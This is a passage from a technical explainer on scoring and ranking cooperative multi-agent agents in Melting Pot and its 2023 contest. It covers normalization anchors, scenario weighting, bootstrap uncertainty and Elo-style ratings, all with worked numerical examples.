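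The researchers avoided this by using the worst and best tested agents as anchors. But if a scenario is too hard for every agent, the least bad one still gets a score of 1. Agapiou and colleagues warn that the scores then look artificially high. These anchors can also inflate tiny differences. In one rock, paper, scissors scenario from 2021, the lowest score was 0.00, V-MPO scored 0.01 and OPRE scored highest with 0.02. Normalization turns these scores into 0, 0.5 and 1. In another scenario of the same game, an exploiter reached 0.39, which suggests that the agents in the first scenario had barely learned to win.

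A random agent's score, used as the lower anchor, does not always mark the bottom of the scale. In scenario 0 of the cooking games in Melting Pot 2.0, the random agent scored better than any other agent. The background players there are competent cooks, and the focal player shares in the reward for what they deliver. The random agent mostly stayed out of their way, while the trained agents interfered. Normalizing between the worst and best tested agents gives the random agent a perfect 1, while using the random agent as the lower anchor gives every trained agent a negative score. Neither set of scores is wrong, since an agent that does more harm than a random one deserves a low score.

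In Coins, a two-player social dilemma, the random agent's score was far too low to be a useful baseline. It earned a large negative return, whereas players who defect against each other usually score around zero and players who cooperate earn large positive returns. All the trained agents got high normalized scores, even though Agapiou and colleagues found from watching their behaviour that none had learned to cooperate.

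Using a random agent as the lower anchor can make a game look almost solved and also reduce its influence on the ranking. Suppose the random agent scores −200, agents that defect score 0, and the best baseline scores 10. The range is 210, so the defectors get a normalized score of 200/210, or 0.95. A new agent that learns to cooperate and earns 50 gets 250/210, or 1.19, which is only 0.24 more than the defectors. If the anchors were the returns from mutual defection and mutual cooperation, 0 and 50, its lead would be 1. With the random agent as anchor, an agent therefore gains little by learning to cooperate in this game.

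### The change of anchors in the 2023 contest

The contest rules set the worst baseline in each scenario to 0 and the best to 1. While teams were still submitting agents, the organizers noticed that the public leaderboard instead set the random agent to 0 and the exploiter to 1, and they told participants in AIcrowd's *Evaluation Score Update*. These agents were the worst and best baselines in most but not all scenarios. The organizers switched to the correct baselines for the leaderboard and the final evaluation. They described the change as "a scale factor on overall score" and did not expect it to change the ranking significantly.

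This is correct within a single scenario, because a larger range shrinks every gap between teams by the same factor. But the derivation shows that the overall order is guaranteed to stay the same only if the ranges in all scenarios change by the same factor. According to the announcement, the ranges changed in only some scenarios, so those scenarios lost weight relative to the rest.

The 2021 data give an idea of the effect's size in one of the contest's games, Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix. In the scenario where a focal player visits unconditional cooperators, the exploiter scored highest and the random agent lowest, so the correction would change nothing. In the scenario where two unconditional cooperators visit six focal players, the random agent scored 1.8, the exploiter 11.5 and the best agent 13.8. The correction would increase the range from 9.7 to 12.0 and reduce the scenario's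 weight by about a fifth. A change of this size could swap two teams with similar totals but would barely change the overall order.

Clean Up is more worrying. The leaderboard's 22 public scenarios included the one in which free riders visit the focal players, which is also on Agapiou and colleagues' list of failed exploiters. The exploiter scored 0.0 there in 2021. Clean Up rewards only eating apples, so no agent can score below zero, and the exploiter's score minus the random agent's could not have been positive. If the leaderboard used similar anchors, this scenario's weight before the correction was enormous, undefined or even negative, unless the software handled it as a special case. The organizers' expectation may still have been right, but it does not follow from the formula. They could have tested it by computing the leaderboard both ways and comparing the orders.

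It is not entirely clear from the final report which anchors the organizers used. In their section on evaluation, Trivedi and colleagues write that they normalized scores with the best and worst results of the baseline solutions from Melting Pot 2.0. In their section on baselines, they write that they used a random policy and exploiters to extract the best and worst methods for the normalized score. The two accounts agree if the random policy and the exploiters were among the baselines and usually came last and first, but they conflict on any scenario where an exploiter did not get the best score. The final ranking used 51 new scenarios, so the organizers could not have taken the anchors from results published in 2022 and would have had to run the baselines again. Anyone who wants to check the ranking needs the resulting 102 anchor values, two for each scenario.

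The meaning of the eight teams' scores above 1.0 also depends on the anchors. The best baseline can differ between scenarios, so an average of 1.0 matches the baselines' combined best results rather than those of any one agent. A team could therefore beat every individual baseline on average and still score below 1.0. If the upper anchor was always the exploiter, a team could exceed 1.0 more easily in scenarios where the exploiter had failed.

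For a separate analysis of the agents' abilities, Trivedi and colleagues rescaled the normalized scores again so that the whole data set ran from 0 to 1. This applies the same change of scale to every score in every scenario, so it cannot change the order of the teams' averages.

### Checks for a bad anchor

A tester should publish both anchors and the range for every scenario next to the normalized scores, so that readers can easily spot zero and negative ranges. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), which tests how well language-model agents tune machine-learning systems, includes an audit to ensure that every range is positive before scoring begins.

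A positive range between the baseline scores can still be too small. In one scenario of Collaborative Cooking: Passable from 2021, the random agent scored 108.8 and the exploiter 118.3. V-MPO scored 67.3, which normalizes to −4.4. Testers can find such cases by comparing the spread of normalized scores across scenarios, and by repeating the baseline runs to see how much the range varies by chance. If a baseline score changes by 5 points between runs, a range of 9.5 is not a reliable unit.

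Some benchmarks limit the damage by capping scores. *AgentHPOBench* restricts each task's score to between −1 and 1. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a test of how language-model agents behave in mixed-motive games, has an option that uses the 5th and 95th percentiles of a separate calibration set as anchors and caps scores at 0 and 1. It also adds a small constant to the range to prevent division by zero. Capping stops one scenario from dominating the average, but it removes real differences. In the first Commons Harvest example, with the random agent and the exploiter as anchors, it would give A3C and V-MPO both a score of 1, although V-MPO earned twice as much. If the range is close to zero, tiny differences between agents can still push their scores to opposite ends of the scale, even with the small constant added.

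Testers should look at scores outside the expected limits before capping them. If an agent beats a supposed best response, the anchor is too low, and the tester can replace it with the new record and recompute all the scores. If several trained agents do worse than the random agent, the tester should watch some episodes to see whether they are obstructing other agents. It also helps to run a few simple agents whose behaviour is easy to interpret, such as one that stands still, one that always defects and one that always cooperates. In Coins, a pair of defectors with a score near 1 would have exposed the problem immediately.

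Finally, the tester can recompute the ranking with a second reasonable pair of anchors. If two agents change places, their order depends on the choice of anchors, and the tester should note this in the published ranking. Contest organizers should run this check on their own baselines and fix the anchors before accepting entries, since changing them later would change the weights that teams have been optimizing for.

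## Averaging across scenarios: selection, weights and uncertainty

Once the scores are on a common scale, most testers average them. An average always refers to some range of situations, and the 2023 contest wrote this into its definition of what it measured. Trivedi and colleagues define the cooperative intelligence of a training method F as its expected return over scenarios:

CI(F) = ∫ R(F, S) dP(S)

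Here R(F, S) is the focal per-capita return of F's players in scenario S, and P is a probability distribution over scenarios that elicit cooperation. For a finite list of scenarios, the integral becomes a weighted sum, Σⱼ pⱼ R(F, Sⱼ), where the weights pⱼ sum to 1.

The definition does not say what P is. If testers drew scenarios at random from P, a plain average would be an unbiased estimate of CI(F). In practice, designers write scenarios one at a time, and they can only write those for which they can build background players. Leibo and colleagues met this limit in Commons Harvest: Partnership, where two players must trust each other to guard the two entrances of an orchard. They could not train bots to trust other players. Instead, they penalized bots for crossing the middle of the room, so each bot stayed on its own side, which happened to make it a good partner. Other kinds of cooperation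 may be missing from the suite because nobody has found a similar workaround for them.

The contest organizers then narrowed the list further, from more than 50 substrates to four that they considered diverse and solvable. *RankShift* (2026), a study of unstable rankings in document parsing, cites earlier work that calls this kind of choice a "benchmark lottery", because it favours systems whose strengths happen to match the chosen tasks.

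### The number of scenarios sets the weights

Averaging over all scenarios weights each substrate by its number of scenarios. The alternative is to average within each substrate first and then across substrates. The 22 public scenarios of 2023 show how much the two methods can differ.

| Substrate | Scenarios | Weight in a scenario mean | Weight in a substrate mean | Weight of each scenario in a substrate mean |
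|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 9 | 41% | 25% | 2.8% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 27% | 25% | 4.2% |
| Territory: Rooms | 4 | 18% | 25% | 6.3% |
| Allelopathic Harvest | 3 | 14% | 25% | 8.3% |

Clean Up has three times as many scenarios as Allelopathic Harvest, so it counts three times as much in a scenario mean. A substrate mean weights the games equally, which makes each Allelopathic Harvest scenario count three times as much as each Clean Up scenario. AIcrowd announced that the contest would use the substrate mean because the games had unequal numbers of scenarios. The choice made no difference for the 12 practice scenarios, because the organizers had drawn three from each game.

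Averaging by substrate also weights some game mechanisms more than others. Eight of the 21 substrates in the 2021 suite are "in the Matrix" games, in which players collect tokens and then compare them in pairs, so this one mechanism gets 38% of the weight in a substrate mean. Version 2.0 includes seven kitchens for Collaborative Cooking, and Agapiou and colleagues report that none of their trained methods did much better than random play in them. A tester could average within such families first, but would then have to decide what counts as a family. At some point the weights have to be based on the purpose of the ranking. For example, they could reflect how often a deployed agent would meet each situation.

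Weights matter most when agents have different strengths. *ReLE* (2026), a benchmark of 304 Chinese language models, compared rankings weighted toward general, professional or reasoning tasks. Changing the weights moved 65% of the models by ten or more places. If one underlying ability had determined all the scores, the ranking would have barely changed.

### A reversal in the Prisoner's Dilemma

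The 2021 results for Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix show how the choice of a weight can determine which of two training methods ranks higher, ordinary A3C or its prosocial variant. With their own training partners, the ordinary players averaged 7.1 points and the prosocial players 20.0, so the ordinary players apparently learned to defect and the prosocial ones to cooperate. The table gives their scores on a scale anchored by the worst and best tested agents.

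| Scenario | Focal players | Background players | A3C | A3C prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7 that always cooperate | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 that always cooperate | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 that defect | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 that seek out partners they have seen collecting "cooperate" tokens | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 1 | 7 that retaliate after two defections | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 1 | 7 that retaliate after one defection | 0.88 | 0.12 |
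| Universalization | 8 copies of one policy | None | 0.30 | 0.87 |

Over scenarios 0 to 5, A3C averages 0.79 and its prosocial variant 0.39. Under universalization the order is reversed, with 0.30 and 0.87. Let u be the weight of universalization, with the rest spread evenly over the other six. The two methods tie when

(1 − u) × (0.792 − 0.388) = u × (0.867 − 0.295)

which gives u = 0.41. A3C ranks first if universalization has less than about 41% of the weight, and the prosocial variant ranks first if it has more. In a plain average of the seven rows, universalization gets 14%, and A3C wins by 0.72 to 0.46.

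Whether 41% is too much depends on the question. A researcher who studies how agents treat strangers could reasonably give universalization no weight, since it involves no strangers. The carmaker from the first section, whose product might fill the roads, could give it more than half of the weight.

The six other scenarios also overlap in what they measure. In the two resident scenarios, the prosocial variant is slightly ahead, by 0.89 to 0.84. A3C's lead comes mainly from the three visitor scenarios, where it averages 0.75 and the prosocial variant 0.08. According to Leibo and colleagues, these three scenarios call for different behaviour. A visitor should exploit the unconditional cooperators, but among the retaliators it should probably cooperate until shortly before the end. Yet A3C did very well among the retaliators too. The rules of the 2021 game may explain this. After an encounter,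 the player with the lower reward has to sit out 200 of the episode's 1,000 steps, while the winner keeps its tokens and can go straight to the next partner. A defector can therefore collect a lot before the retaliation spreads. If that is what happened, the average counts the same habit of defecting three times.

A3C leads by only 0.63 to 0.61 if a tester instead gives visitor scenarios, resident scenarios and universalization a third of the weight each, and leaves out scenario 3 because it has equal numbers of both kinds of player.

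### Uneven winners in 2023

In the 2023 contest, the top two teams excelled in a few substrates and did very badly in others. Trivedi and colleagues compared the abilities of eight teams and found that the overall winner was the weakest in Prisoner's Dilemma, while a team with a low overall rank was the strongest in Allelopathic Harvest. The organizers blame overfitting to particular games. They also suspect that the final scenarios resembled the public ones more closely than they intended, which would have rewarded teams for tuning their agents to the public set.

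They write that, in hindsight, ranking teams on their scores in each substrate would have prevented anyone from winning this way. The announced rule already gave the four substrates equal weights, but equal weights do not prevent an uneven team from winning. In a mean, a large surplus in one game makes up for a failure in another, and the contest's normalized scores had no upper limit. A team that scored 2.2, 1.6, 0.3 and 0.3 in the four games would beat a team that scored 1.05 in all of them, by 1.10 to 1.05, even though the winner fell far below the best baseline in half the games.

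The organizers could have prevented this by requiring a minimum score in every game. They could also have ranked the teams within each game and combined the places, so that a score of 2.2 would count for no more than any other first place. Combining places is a form of voting and has its own problems, discussed in a later section.

### Medians, geometric means and worst cases

Other averages treat uneven results differently. The next table applies five of them to the seven Clean Up columns from the first section, again dividing each column by its highest entry. The interquartile mean of seven scores drops the lowest 1.75 and the highest 1.75, so the second-lowest and second-highest scores each have a weight of 0.25. The *geometric mean* of n scores is the nth root of their product.

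| Training method | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean | Geometric mean | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-MPO prosocial | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| A3C prosocial | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.12 |
| OPRE prosocial | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| OPRE | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Prosocial V-MPO ranks first in every column. Prosocial A3C ranks second in the first three columns and prosocial OPRE in the last two. Second place changes because of the scenario with free riders, where prosocial A3C earned 3.5 points per player and prosocial OPRE earned 18.7.

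The median and the interquartile mean protect a ranking from outliers, such as the enormous scores that a tiny normalization range produces. But they ignore extreme scores, and in a test of cooperation a very low score may be the most important result. With seven scenarios, an agent could fail completely in its three weakest without lowering its median. These measures are better suited to handling noise within a scenario than differences between scenarios.

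The geometric mean penalizes uneven results. In the invented contest, it would rank the steady team first, by 1.05 to 0.75. It also removes the hidden weight of each scenario's range, described in the previous section, because dividing all the scores in a column by the same number changes every agent's geometric mean by the same factor and leaves the order unchanged. However, this holds only if the lower anchor is zero. The geometric mean also requires non-negative scores, and a single zero makes an agent's mean zero regardless of its other scores. OPRE gets 0.00 here although it has the second-highest score in two of the seven scenarios.

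Ranking agents by their worst scenario score suits a buyer who cannot tolerate any failure. It is fragile as a general rule because it uses very little data, only one scenario per agent. It also cannot separate agents when one scenario is too hard for all of them. Averaging each agent's lowest quarter of scores is a reasonable compromise.

### Noise between episodes and the luck of the draw

An average score is uncertain for at least two reasons. Players' returns vary between episodes, even with the same policies in the same scenario. The choice of scenarios is also partly due to chance, since another team of designers would have written different ones. Running more episodes reduces only the first kind of uncertainty.

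Suppose the tester draws n scenarios at random from P and runs k episodes of each. Let B be the variance of an agent's true scores between scenarios, and W the variance between episodes of the same scenario. The standard error of the agent's average is then

standard error = √((B + W/k) / n)

If B and W are both 0.16 and there are 51 scenarios, the standard error is 0.063 with 4 episodes per scenario and 0.056 with 80. Adding more episodes would not reduce it below 0.056, but using four times as many scenarios would halve it. To compare two agents, the tester should apply the formula to the differences between their scores, since both agents face the same scenarios.

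Trivedi and colleagues recomputed the contest ranking with the interquartile mean and got the same order, although the teams' scores were much closer together. Because they took this mean over episodes, the check shows that a few unusual episodes did not determine the order. Neither the check nor the 80 episodes per scenario in the final shows that the order would hold with a different set of 51 scenarios.

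Writing more scenarios helps less if they resemble the existing ones. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind state-of-the-art claims, argues that tasks in one benchmark often share design choices and data sources, so adding more tasks does not guarantee a stable ranking. In Melting Pot, all the scenarios of a substrate share a map and a set of rewards.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured a similar effect in 22 benchmarks for language-model agents. They separate the lasting differences between models from differences that appear only in one benchmark or one task. Their formula also has terms for scaffolds, the software through which a model acts. Without those terms, and with substrates in place of benchmarks and scenarios in place of tasks, it becomes

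reliability = A / (A + G/s + E/(s × k))

where s is the number of substrates and k now stands for the number of scenarios in each. A is the variance of agents' lasting abilities, G the variance of advantages that are specific to one substrate, and E the remaining variance. A reliability of 1 means that the ranking reflects only lasting differences.

If A = 1, G = 2 and E = 4, four substrates of 13 scenarios each give a reliability of 0.63. Adding infinitely many scenarios to the same four substrates would raise it only to 0.67, while spreading the original 52 scenarios over 26 substrates would raise it to 0.87. The values of A, G and E are invented, but Hardy and colleagues found a similar gain in their data. For the same number of tasks, they project a reliability of about 0.44 with one benchmark and 0.75 with nine.

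The calculation assumes that setting up a new benchmark takes no work. This is roughly true for an organizer who can choose from the 50 substrates of Melting Pot, but not for the entrants, who have to train a separate population for every game.

### Three checks on a ranking

A tester can check how much a ranking depends on the selection and weights without running new episodes. The example below uses the 2021 results for the four games of the 2023 contest. It covers 20 situations: seven each from Clean Up and Prisoner's Dilemma, and three each from the other two games, including universalization. Each score is a fraction of the highest score that any of the six trained methods reached in that situation.

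| Training method | Allelopathic Harvest | Clean Up | Prisoner's Dilemma | Territory: Rooms | Substrate mean | Scenario mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.87 | 1.00 | **0.70** | 0.62 |
| OPRE | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| V-MPO prosocial | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.65 | **0.69** |
| A3C prosocial | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| OPRE prosocial | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
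| V-MPO | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

A3C ranks first by the substrate mean, while prosocial V-MPO ranks first by the scenario mean. The ranking also depends on which games are included. Over the whole 2021 suite, V-MPO ranked first among the three ordinary algorithms, followed by OPRE and then A3C, but in these four games the order is reversed.

The top-ranked agent depends on which substrates are included. When one substrate is left out at a time, A3C stays first without Clean Up, but removing either Allelopathic Harvest or Prisoner's Dilemma puts prosocial V-MPO first, and removing Territory: Rooms puts OPRE first. The ranking therefore does not support a claim that any of the three is the best cooperator.

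**One check is to find which weights keep the leader first.** If Clean Up has weight w and the other three games share the rest equally, A3C leads as long as w is below 29%. Clean Up's weight is 25% in the substrate mean, 35% in this scenario mean, and 41% in a scenario mean over the contest's public set. The leader therefore depends on whether the average is taken over substrates or scenarios, both of which are ordinary choices.

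**Bootstrap over scenarios or substrates.** A *bootstrap* imitates a new draw of the test set. The tester picks scenarios or substrates at random from the existing ones, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. The tester then recomputes the ranking and repeats the process many times. Resampling scenarios within each substrate tests how the agents would fare with other strangers in the same games, while resampling whole substrates, with their scenarios kept together, tests how they would fare in other games.

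Four substrates give only 4⁴ = 256 possible draws, few enough to enumerate. A3C comes first in 157 (61%), prosocial V-MPO in 67 (26%), OPRE in 28 (11%) and prosocial OPRE in 4 (2%). Prosocial V-MPO wins exactly those draws in which Clean Up appears at least twice. Four games are too few for these percentages to be precise, and no bootstrap can show what would happen in a kind of game that the suite lacks.

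The winner can be just as uncertain on a large test set. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) applied a bootstrap to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks with results for 173 systems. Two systems tied for first at 79.2%, but one kept first place in only 30.5% of the resamples and the other in 29.0%. The researchers placed 13 systems in a top tier whose order they could not determine from the data. Because the ordinary bootstrap can be unreliable when systems are nearly tied, they drew only N^0.9 of the N tasks for each resample, which would be 34 of the contest's 51 scenarios.

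Xu and colleagues also estimate that the leaders' score is 0.9 percentage points too high. The winner has usually had some luck, so the winning score tends to overstate the winner's ability. Luck had another way to affect the ranking in the 2023 contest, because each team was ranked by the best of up to three submissions.

A bootstrap can cover several sources of random variation. *One prompt is not enough* (2026), a study of models that turn text into numerical representations, resamples both the tasks and the prompts used for each task. For cooperative agents, the equivalent would be to resample substrates, then scenarios, then training runs, then episodes. The 2021 data have only one training run per method and substrate, so the example above leaves out variation between training runs, which may be large.

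### Varied tests give less stable rankings

A more varied set of games makes a test more representative, but it also makes the ranking more sensitive to details of the scoring. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, examined seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. They measured how much the order of the models differed between tasks in each benchmark. They then looked for changes that alter the final ranking as much as possible without changing the order within any task. Adding random labels to a task is one such change. Like a larger normalization range, it compresses the differences between models without reordering them. The more the order differed between tasks, the more such changes could alter the final ranking.

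Their measure of diversity is easy to compute. For n tasks and m models, add up each model's ranks over all the tasks, and let Σ be the sum of the squared deviations of these totals from their average. Then

diversity = 1 − 12Σ / (n²(m³ − m))

The diversity is 0 if all tasks produce the same ranking of the models. In the four-game table, the rank totals of the six methods are 9, 13, 13, 15, 18 and 16, from top to bottom. Their average is 14, so Σ = 48 and the diversity is 1 − 576/3,360 = 0.83. Four random orders would give 0.75 on average, so in these data the rankings from the four contest games agree no more than random orders would.

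The overall order therefore comes mostly from the weights. The individual games are still informative, since the ordinary methods did well in some and the prosocial ones did well in Clean Up, for the reasons given earlier. A tester with results like these should publish the four columns and explain the weights behind any overall order. *BenchBench* (2024), an open-source Python package from Social Foundations of Computation, computes both diversity and sensitivity for a table of scores.

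### The reversal between 2021 and 2022

As the first section described, the order of the three main algorithms changed between the two versions of Melting Pot. A3C, renamed ACB, moved from last place to first, while V-MPO stayed ahead of OPRE.

The new suite was much larger, but the algorithm had also changed, so this is not clear evidence that rankings depend on the choice of scenarios. Agapiou and colleagues had added PopArt, a component that rescales rewards, and they suspect it was the main cause. PopArt lets the same settings work in games whose rewards differ by orders of magnitude, which is a large advantage in a suite as varied as this one.

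Several other things changed at the same time. The researchers had to readjust the agents' settings for the new computing set-up. They also made OPRE average the information about its co-players instead of placing it side by side, and suspect that averaging hurts its performance in games with many players. Some games changed but kept their names. In Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, the reward for defecting against a cooperator rose from 4 to 5. The researchers warn against treating the results as definitive about any of the methods.

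Researchers could separate these causes by running the 2021 and 2022 versions of each algorithm on both sets of scenarios. If the 2022 version of ACB also wins on the old scenarios, the algorithm improved. If the 2021 version of A3C wins on the new ones, the choice of scenarios is enough to explain the change. The second possibility is plausible because A3C beats the other two ordinary algorithms in the four-game example, which uses only the 2021 results.

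## Elo ratings from scenario results

An *Elo rating* depends only on which agent did better, whereas the averages in the previous section depend on how far apart the agents' scores are. Arpad Elo devised the system for chess, where a game has a winner but no useful score to average. Each player gets one number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts how often one will beat the other.

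### The formula and the fit

If agents i and j have ratings rᵢ and rⱼ, then

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

A lead of 100 points corresponds to a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 points to 91%, or odds of ten to one. After each match, the rating changes according to how surprising the result was:

new rᵢ = old rᵢ + K × (S − P(i beats j))

S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. K, usually 16 or 32, scales the rating change. The opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

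Chess needs these running updates because players improve over the years. A tester with a finished score table can instead fit all the results at once, using the *Bradley-Terry model*. It gives each agent a strength wᵢ = 10^(rᵢ/400), which turns the Elo formula into P(i beats j) = wᵢ/(wᵢ + wⱼ). The tester then looks for the ratings that make the observed results most probable. If nᵢⱼ is the number of times i beat j, these are the ratings that maximize

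Σᵢ Σⱼ nᵢⱼ log P(i beats j)

At the maximum, each agent's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proves this property for win rates. So if every pair of agents has played the same number of matches, the Elo order is the order of total wins. The Clean Up table from the first section meets this condition, because each of its seven columns gives one match between every pair of methods, for a total of 21 matches per method.

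| Training method | Wins out of 21 | Elo rating (average set to 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| V-MPO prosocial | 18 | 1,254 |
| A3C prosocial | 13 | 1,074 |
| OPRE prosocial | 6 | 853 |
| OPRE | 5 | 819 |

If V-MPO had won all 21 matches, no finite rating would have been the best fit, because a higher one would always fit better. Testers therefore often add a penalty on extreme ratings, and an unbeaten agent's lead then depends on the size of that penalty.

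### Two ways to make a match

Elo ratings are calculated from matches, as in chess, but the agents in a score table may never have played each other. There are two common ways to derive matches from cooperation tests.

In a *same-scenario match*, the tester compares two agents that each played the same scenario with the same background players. The agent with the higher focal return wins. The Clean Up ratings above use such matches.

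In a *same-episode match*, the tester compares players who took part in one episode together. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) does this with ten language models in 22 social games. In most of the games, the player who ends the episode with more points wins the match. In team games, the researchers compare the two teams' scores.

An episode with many players produces many matches. In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) turned each seven-player game of Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, into 21 matches. Unless the tester corrects for this, one such game counts as much as 21 two-player games. The 21 results depend on the same luck, so a bootstrap should resample whole episodes. He and colleagues resample the match counts instead, which may make their confidence intervals too narrow for games with several players.

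### A narrow win counts as much as a wide one

Suppose agent A narrowly beats agent B in two scenarios and loses the third badly.

| Scenario | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.50 | A |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.60 | A |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.80 | B |
| Mean | 0.44 | 0.63 | B |

A has two wins and B has one, so the fitted difference is 400 × log₁₀(2/1), or about 120 points in A's favour. But B's mean score is 0.19 higher. Elo would give A the same 120-point lead if A had scored zero in the third scenario.

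The result also depends on whether a match compares average scores or single episodes. Suppose each agent's scores are normally distributed across episodes, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the tester compares randomly chosen episodes, A wins only 56% of the matches in scenario 1, 53% in scenario 2, and practically none in scenario 3. Its overall win rate is 36%, which puts B ahead by about 99 points. Comparing single episodes therefore restores some information about margins, but only relative to the noise in each scenario. If a scenario's scores are very consistent, a trivial difference would still produce a long series of wins.

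### Why testers use it anyway

An advantage of ignoring margins is that scenarios no longer need a common scale. In the earlier example with one Commons Harvest and one cooking scenario, A3C and V-MPO would each win once and tie overall, whatever the anchors. Smith and colleagues explain that the organizers of the 2024 Concordia Contest chose Elo partly because randomized settings made raw scores incomparable.

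Elo can also be used when some results are missing. If two agents have played different scenarios, their average scores may differ only because one had the harder set. Matches that compare agents on the same scenario avoid this problem, and agents that share no scenario can still be linked through a third agent. If A beats B at odds of two to one, and B beats C at the same odds, the model predicts that A beats C at four to one, a lead of about 240 points. This prediction depends on the assumption that odds multiply in this way.

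Many readers already know Elo from chess or language model leaderboards and can convert a difference in ratings into a chance of winning.

### Order effects and repeated entries

When ratings are updated after each match, they depend on the order of the matches. If A and B start with equal ratings and K is 32, A leads by 23 points after two wins followed by a loss, but by 35 points after a loss followed by two wins. Both leads are well below the 120 points from the full fit, because three updates of this size cannot move the ratings that far.

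*OpaqueToolsBench* (2026), a test of how agents learn to use poorly documented tools, reduces the effect of game order on Elo ratings by shuffling 300 finished chess games into 1,000 random orders and averaging the final ratings. The Bradley-Terry fit removes the effect altogether, so a tester with a finished score table has no reason to use running updates. He et al. chose the fit because it ignores game order and because six episodes per pair of models in each game were too few for running updates to settle.

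The full fit is still sensitive to repeated scenarios. In the invented example, a duplicate of scenario 3 would make A and B tie at two wins each, and a second duplicate would put B ahead. An average has the same weakness, but Elo is also sensitive to repeated agents. In the Clean Up table, OPRE beats prosocial A3C in two situations and prosocial OPRE beats it in one. Adding two more copies of prosocial A3C would therefore raise OPRE's total from 5 to 9 and prosocial OPRE's from 6 to 8. OPRE would move ahead, although neither method's scores would have changed and prosocial OPRE would still win their direct comparison by four to three.

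Copies of an agent can also distort the predicted chances of winning. In an example from Lanctot and colleagues, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B in the population, Elo predicts that A beats C only 63% of the time.

Such copies need not be deliberate. Contest teams submit several versions of one agent or start from the same public baseline, and researchers test variants of one algorithm. In simulations for *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026), adding eight near-copies to a field of eight agents generally increased the ranking errors of the methods compared. Testers can at least check whether the order stays the same when they keep only one entry from each family of agents. The next section describes a method that is immune to exact copies.

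### Cycles, and what one number leaves out

Some groups of agents have no natural order. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A equally often, as in rock, paper, scissors, all three get the same Elo rating, and Elo predicts a 50% chance for every match. A score table can contain such a cycle when scenarios favour different agents. If three scenarios rank the agents A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in two of the three scenarios.

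Balduzzi and colleagues found three Go programs that beat one another in a cycle. A version of AlphaGo that used its value network (which judges positions) beat a version that used its policy network (which proposes moves) in 70% of games. The policy version always beat Zen, and Zen beat the value version in 60% of games. Elo ratings fitted to eight programs predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three match-ups.

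Their repair, *multidimensional Elo*, gives each agent a pair of extra numbers, aᵢ and bᵢ, besides its rating:

P(i beats j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ + aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

One unit of r is about 174 ordinary Elo points. The extra term can represent a cycle. For example, if A, B and C have equal ratings and their pairs (a, b) lie 120 degrees apart on a circle with a radius of about 1.6, each agent beats the next one around the circle 90% of the time. Applied to the Go programs, the method predicted all three favourites correctly. It gave them win probabilities of 72%, 98% and 54%, compared with observed win rates of 70%, 100% and 60%. Some improvement is expected because the method fits two more numbers for each program. More pairs of numbers can describe more complicated cycles.

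Multidimensional Elo improves predictions more than it improves rankings. The ranking still comes from the main rating r, which is the agent's average log-odds of winning against the whole field. Lanctot and colleagues point out that copies of an agent can still distort this rating. If a second copy of C is added to the cycle above, B has two opponents that it usually beats, and A has two that it usually loses to. B's main rating is then 191 ordinary Elo points above A's, even though A beats B 90% of the time. The extra numbers correct the prediction for that match, but the ranking still puts B ahead.

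Elo can also go wrong without any cycle. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, consider three players. Player 1 narrowly beats both of the others, and player 2 almost always beats player 3. If player 1 beats each of the others with probability 0.6 and player 2 beats player 3 with probability 0.95, player 1 averages 1.20 wins over its two match-ups and player 2 averages 1.35, so Elo ranks player 2 first. This is a mistake if the aim is to find the player who beats every rival, but reasonable if it is to find the one who wins most often against this field.

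Their alternative, the *disc rating*, gives each player two numbers, u and v, and predicts P(i beats j) = σ(uᵢvⱼ − vᵢuⱼ). When every v is positive, players rank in order of u/v, and v controls how decisive their matches are. In this example, the disc rating ranks player 1 first. It predicted new match-ups better than Elo did on data from real games, including chess and StarCraft II.

*Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) introduces Elo-RCC, which combines running Elo updates with a table of how categories of players fare against each other. In rock-paper-scissors and the strategy game Age of Empires II, it was about as accurate as a more complex method based on neural networks.

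With few matches, chance alone can produce a cycle, so a tester should check that the cycles are real before using a more complex model. For language models playing the hidden-role game Werewolf, *Game Arena* (2026) found about two cycles per sample of 1,000 games and none in the full data. The Elo order also agreed with the order from several voting rules.

### When winning means outscoring a partner

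In chess, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the whole aim is to outscore the opponent. But in the mixed-motive games used to test cooperation, a player can outscore its partner and still do badly, as the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma game in Melting Pot 2.0 show. In each cell, the agent's points come first.

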